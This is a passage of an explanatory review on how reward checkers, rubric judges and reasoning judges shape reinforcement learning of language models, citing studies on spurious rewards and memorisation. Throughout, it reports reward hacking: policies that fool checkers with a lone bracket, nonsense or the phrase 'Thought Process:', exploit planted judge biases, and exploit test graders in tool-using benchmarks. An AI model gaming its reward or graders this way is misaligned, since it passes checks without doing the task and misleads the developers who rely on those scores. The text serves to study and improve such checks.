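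A checker's accuracy also depends on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one of those studies, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The same study found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

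### Random errors and exploitable ones

Training depends on how much more reward a correct answer earns, on average, than a wrong one:

difference = 1 − (share of correct answers rejected) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

One study in Gupta and Joshi's review compared two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.50. In the running example, where 1% of answers are correct at the start and β = 0.1, random errors at these rates would lower the final share of correct answers from 99.6% to 98.7% with the first checker and to 60% with the second.

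Experiments confirm that training can work despite many random errors in the rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5 7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a policy can trigger do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe another study, in which researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was unaltered. When the trigger was instead to open the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't have this effect, because answers that used it received too little reward compared with ordinary answers.

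An altered checker of this kind is equivalent to a reward model with a very large style bias. Suppose that before training, one answer in 10,000 to a hard question is correct and one in 1,000 is wrong but contains the trigger. At β = 0.1, about 87% of the trained policy's answers would contain the trigger and 9% would be correct.

Model-based checkers have such triggers without anyone planting them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5 7B using only rules to check its answers, which raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. They then added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to re-examine the answers that the rules had rejected. The score reached 57.3, and training took about a quarter longer. Fine-tuning this second checker raised the share of wrongly rejected answers that it recognised as correct from 49% to 62%. But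 the policy trained with the fine-tuned checker reached only 55.6 at its best, and its performance later collapsed. It had learned to answer with a single bracket or a long run of nonsense, which the checker accepted.

Checkers that give a verdict directly, without first writing out their reasoning, were much harder to fool. The researchers tried 13 kinds of misleading answer on a range of checkers. The most effective kind fooled one general mathematics model 77.9% of the time, while the main kinds fooled the direct checkers at most about 1% of the time. When they trained a policy with a direct checker, the reward stayed very close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict.

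### Right answers without the right work

A perfectly accurate checker can still reward bad reasoning. Suppose a policy applies the false rule that century years are never leap years. It will correctly answer that February had 28 days in 1900, and training will reinforce that reasoning, even though it gives the wrong answer for 2000. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point in its title. One way to test a chain of reasoning is to give it to a second model with the question and see whether that model reaches the same answer.

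Developers can try to reward the reasoning directly with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, but this brings back a learned score and its biases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers trained a policy against such a model with GRPO. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of it must have come from the wording. In another study, a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the whole reward.

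With code, the equivalent problem is a program that passes its tests without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi report a 2026 benchmark in which 13 frontier models used software tools on tasks graded by a script. The models exploited the grader at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Making the graders more secure reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how often the models completed the tasks. The benchmark was designed to measure exploits, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

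Weak tests don't always lead to exploitation. One experiment trained a policy on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. These false passes inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests that the policy never learned to exploit the tests.

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks found 4,833 possible faults. Some statements were trivially true, which inflated scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them.

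### Gains from random rewards

An improvement in accuracy after training with a checker doesn't prove that the checker caused it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems under five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | An answer earned 1 if it | Gain in percentage points |
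|---|---|---|
| Correct | matched the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matched the starting policy's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | matched a most common answer that was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | won a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | contained a box with something in it | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, accuracy either barely changed or fell under random and incorrect rewards. On the 2025 AIME problems, which were newer than Qwen's training data, rewards that did not use reference answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

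Style explains part of the gain. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change alone would have added about 10 percentage points, nearly half of the gain.

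Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", right or wrong. This improved accuracy in the Qwen2.5-Math models but helped other models little. Rewarding style alone can thus raise accuracy when the style comes with a useful way of working. When the researchers made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python", the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose by 15 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 21.6. The format reward also stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when answers with code could no longer earn it.

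This still doesn't explain why random rewards would favour code. They are as likely to go to an answer without code as to one with it, so their average effect should be zero. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, a limit GRPO takes from PPO on how far one update can change a word's probability. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability, so with a typical setting of 20%, a word at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This could favour habits that are already common.

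Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words. They also saw gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They argue that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. In their formula, if n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards cancel n(G − n)/G of the useful signal on average, which is all of it. The formula can therefore help explain why stronger models vary less between runs, but not where an average gain would come from.

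Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen reproduced none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

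Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse. They also found that Qwen's official chat format had lowered the model's starting score on MATH-500, so much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format.

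Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the Qwen model that Shao and colleagues had trained. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more and more predictable to the model, but the full text of the problems and answers became less predictable. For Llama, both became less predictable. The researchers traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower performance on the memorised problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

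Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training on synthetic arithmetic problems. Random rewards did little for versions saved during most of that training. For a version saved soon after the model moved to a more selective mixture of data, they raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Four of those runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the others did much worse. Across 12 versions from this later period, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

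In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training on random rewards can apparently make a model better at using skills it already has, at least in some runs.

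No single explanation covers all of these results, but a developer who claims that a checker caused a gain should compare it with random and format-only rewards, use problems newer than the model, and repeat the test on other model families. Most existing evidence doesn't meet this standard. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Tao and colleagues' comparison of checked and learned rewards used Qwen3 4B as one of its two policies. Yan and colleagues found signs of memorised benchmarks in the larger Qwen3 8B, so some of the improvement over the starting score in Tao and colleagues' comparison could be recall, although recall wouldn't explain why one reward did better than another.

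Correct rewards gave the largest gain on MATH-500, and only they worked reliably on Wu and colleagues' new problems, so the random-reward results also don't show that checking is useless.

### Rubric rewards

Many requests have no single correct answer for a checker to find. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

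reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric for advice on a twisted ankle gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 2 for advising rest, 2 for ice and 1 for raising the foot. An answer that covers everything except when to see a doctor earns 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5, the same as an answer that explains only when to see a doctor. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the standard formula, because a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. One remedy it considers is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group.

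*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and others, is one of the papers that established the method. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that rubric quality matters. Policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, when the rubric writer could see a reference answer, and 32.0 when it couldn't.

A rubric should leave less room for style than a single overall score, because the judge has to answer specific questions. Some evidence suggests rubrics help. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2025 study by Viswanathan and others in which a judge with a checklist did worse than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better policies when used for training.

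The judge's biases can still enter the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. The researchers planted eight biases in judges to test whether policies would exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 training steps.

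In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they used three frontier models to check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The first two rows of the table show how often all three models judged that a criterion had not been met.

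| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: new credit that was wrong | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: new credit that was wrong | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy | peaked at 0.293, then fell | still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, a familiar pattern in over-optimisation. The weak judge's typical mistakes were crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about one-seventh as often.

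Even the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. Strong models preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so adding more claims could raise the score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria were associated with longer answers and lower overall ratings, though the evidence is only correlational. Model judges usually favour long answers, so their preference for the starting policy is more convincing. A rubric can therefore bring back a bias towards length even when no criterion mentions length and the judge applies each one fairly accurately.

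Other papers report similar problems and propose fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that true quality rose and then fell when policies trained on rubrics faced different kinds of task. It randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for faults in the rubric and corrects them before training. It's hard to say yet how well either approach controls style.

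### Judges that reason before scoring

A reasoning reward model writes out an analysis of an answer before scoring it, which should help it catch errors that a quick impression would miss, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. But several small models that write an assessment first did poorly on RM-Bench, and the checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that wrote out their reasoning were easier to fool.

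Larger models are not always safer judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models judged whether an answer matched a reference. The researchers submitted answers with no content, such as a single symbol or an opening phrase like "Thought Process:". On average, Llama 3 70B accepted these 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%. During training with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of one policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". This is an extreme case of style bias, because the phrase sounds like the start of careful work but nothing follows it.

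In a direct comparison of judges for open-ended tasks, policies exploited the judges without reasoning at every size tested. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a gold judge, but Gupta and Joshi report that these policies had learned to write answers that also fooled it. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. A gold judge can share the training judge's errors, just as a gold reward model can.

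### How far checks can extend

There is a good case that checked rewards can reach far beyond school mathematics and programming contests. Many questions have a trusted answer, even if no simple program can compare it with what the policy wrote. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) makes use of such answers by treating the policy's reasoning as a hidden step on the way to the reference:

P(reference) = sum over all chains of reasoning of P(reasoning) × P(reference after that reasoning)

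Training then favours reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. If recalling the century rule raises the policy's probability of "28" from 0.3 to 0.9, that reasoning gets more credit. Nobody has to write a checker, so the method can also use references such as long proofs, which a program can't check by word-for-word matching.

Gupta and Joshi review several related methods, one of which rewards the average probability that the policy gives to each word of the reference answer. On general questions, this reward scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one. Such rewards still score correct answers too low when their wording differs from the reference. With a long reference, they could favour answers that match its style as well as its content.

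A small amount of checking can also help a lot. Without any outside check, a policy can use its own majority answer as the reference. This often works at first because, even when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly earn no reward. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Over longer training, the policy can come to assign high probability to wrong answers. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. When researchers instead required a Lean proof of the majority answer, three models did about as well on average as when trained with the true answers.

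Better checkers extend checked rewards to more tasks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that a strong model-based checker mattered most when answers were hard to verify. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on an outside test.

Before a program can check an answer, somebody has to write the formal statement, the tests or the rubric, and training will tend to exploit whatever they leave out. One system that translated answers into Lean before proving them was still wrong in about 15% of the cases it accepted. A checker can also become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that judged answers without a reference and caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

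The two sides differ mainly on whether the quality of an answer can be divided into parts and judged separately. This seems mostly possible for factual questions, and the results with reference answers are encouraging. It is much less clear for advice or essays, where relevance and conciseness depend on the whole answer. For example, a rubric for replies to someone panicking about a presentation could include suggesting a breathing exercise, which a judge could check quite reliably. If the rubric also included being reassuring, the judge would have to rely on its own sense of what reassuring writing sounds like, and the policy would again be training on a preference for tone.
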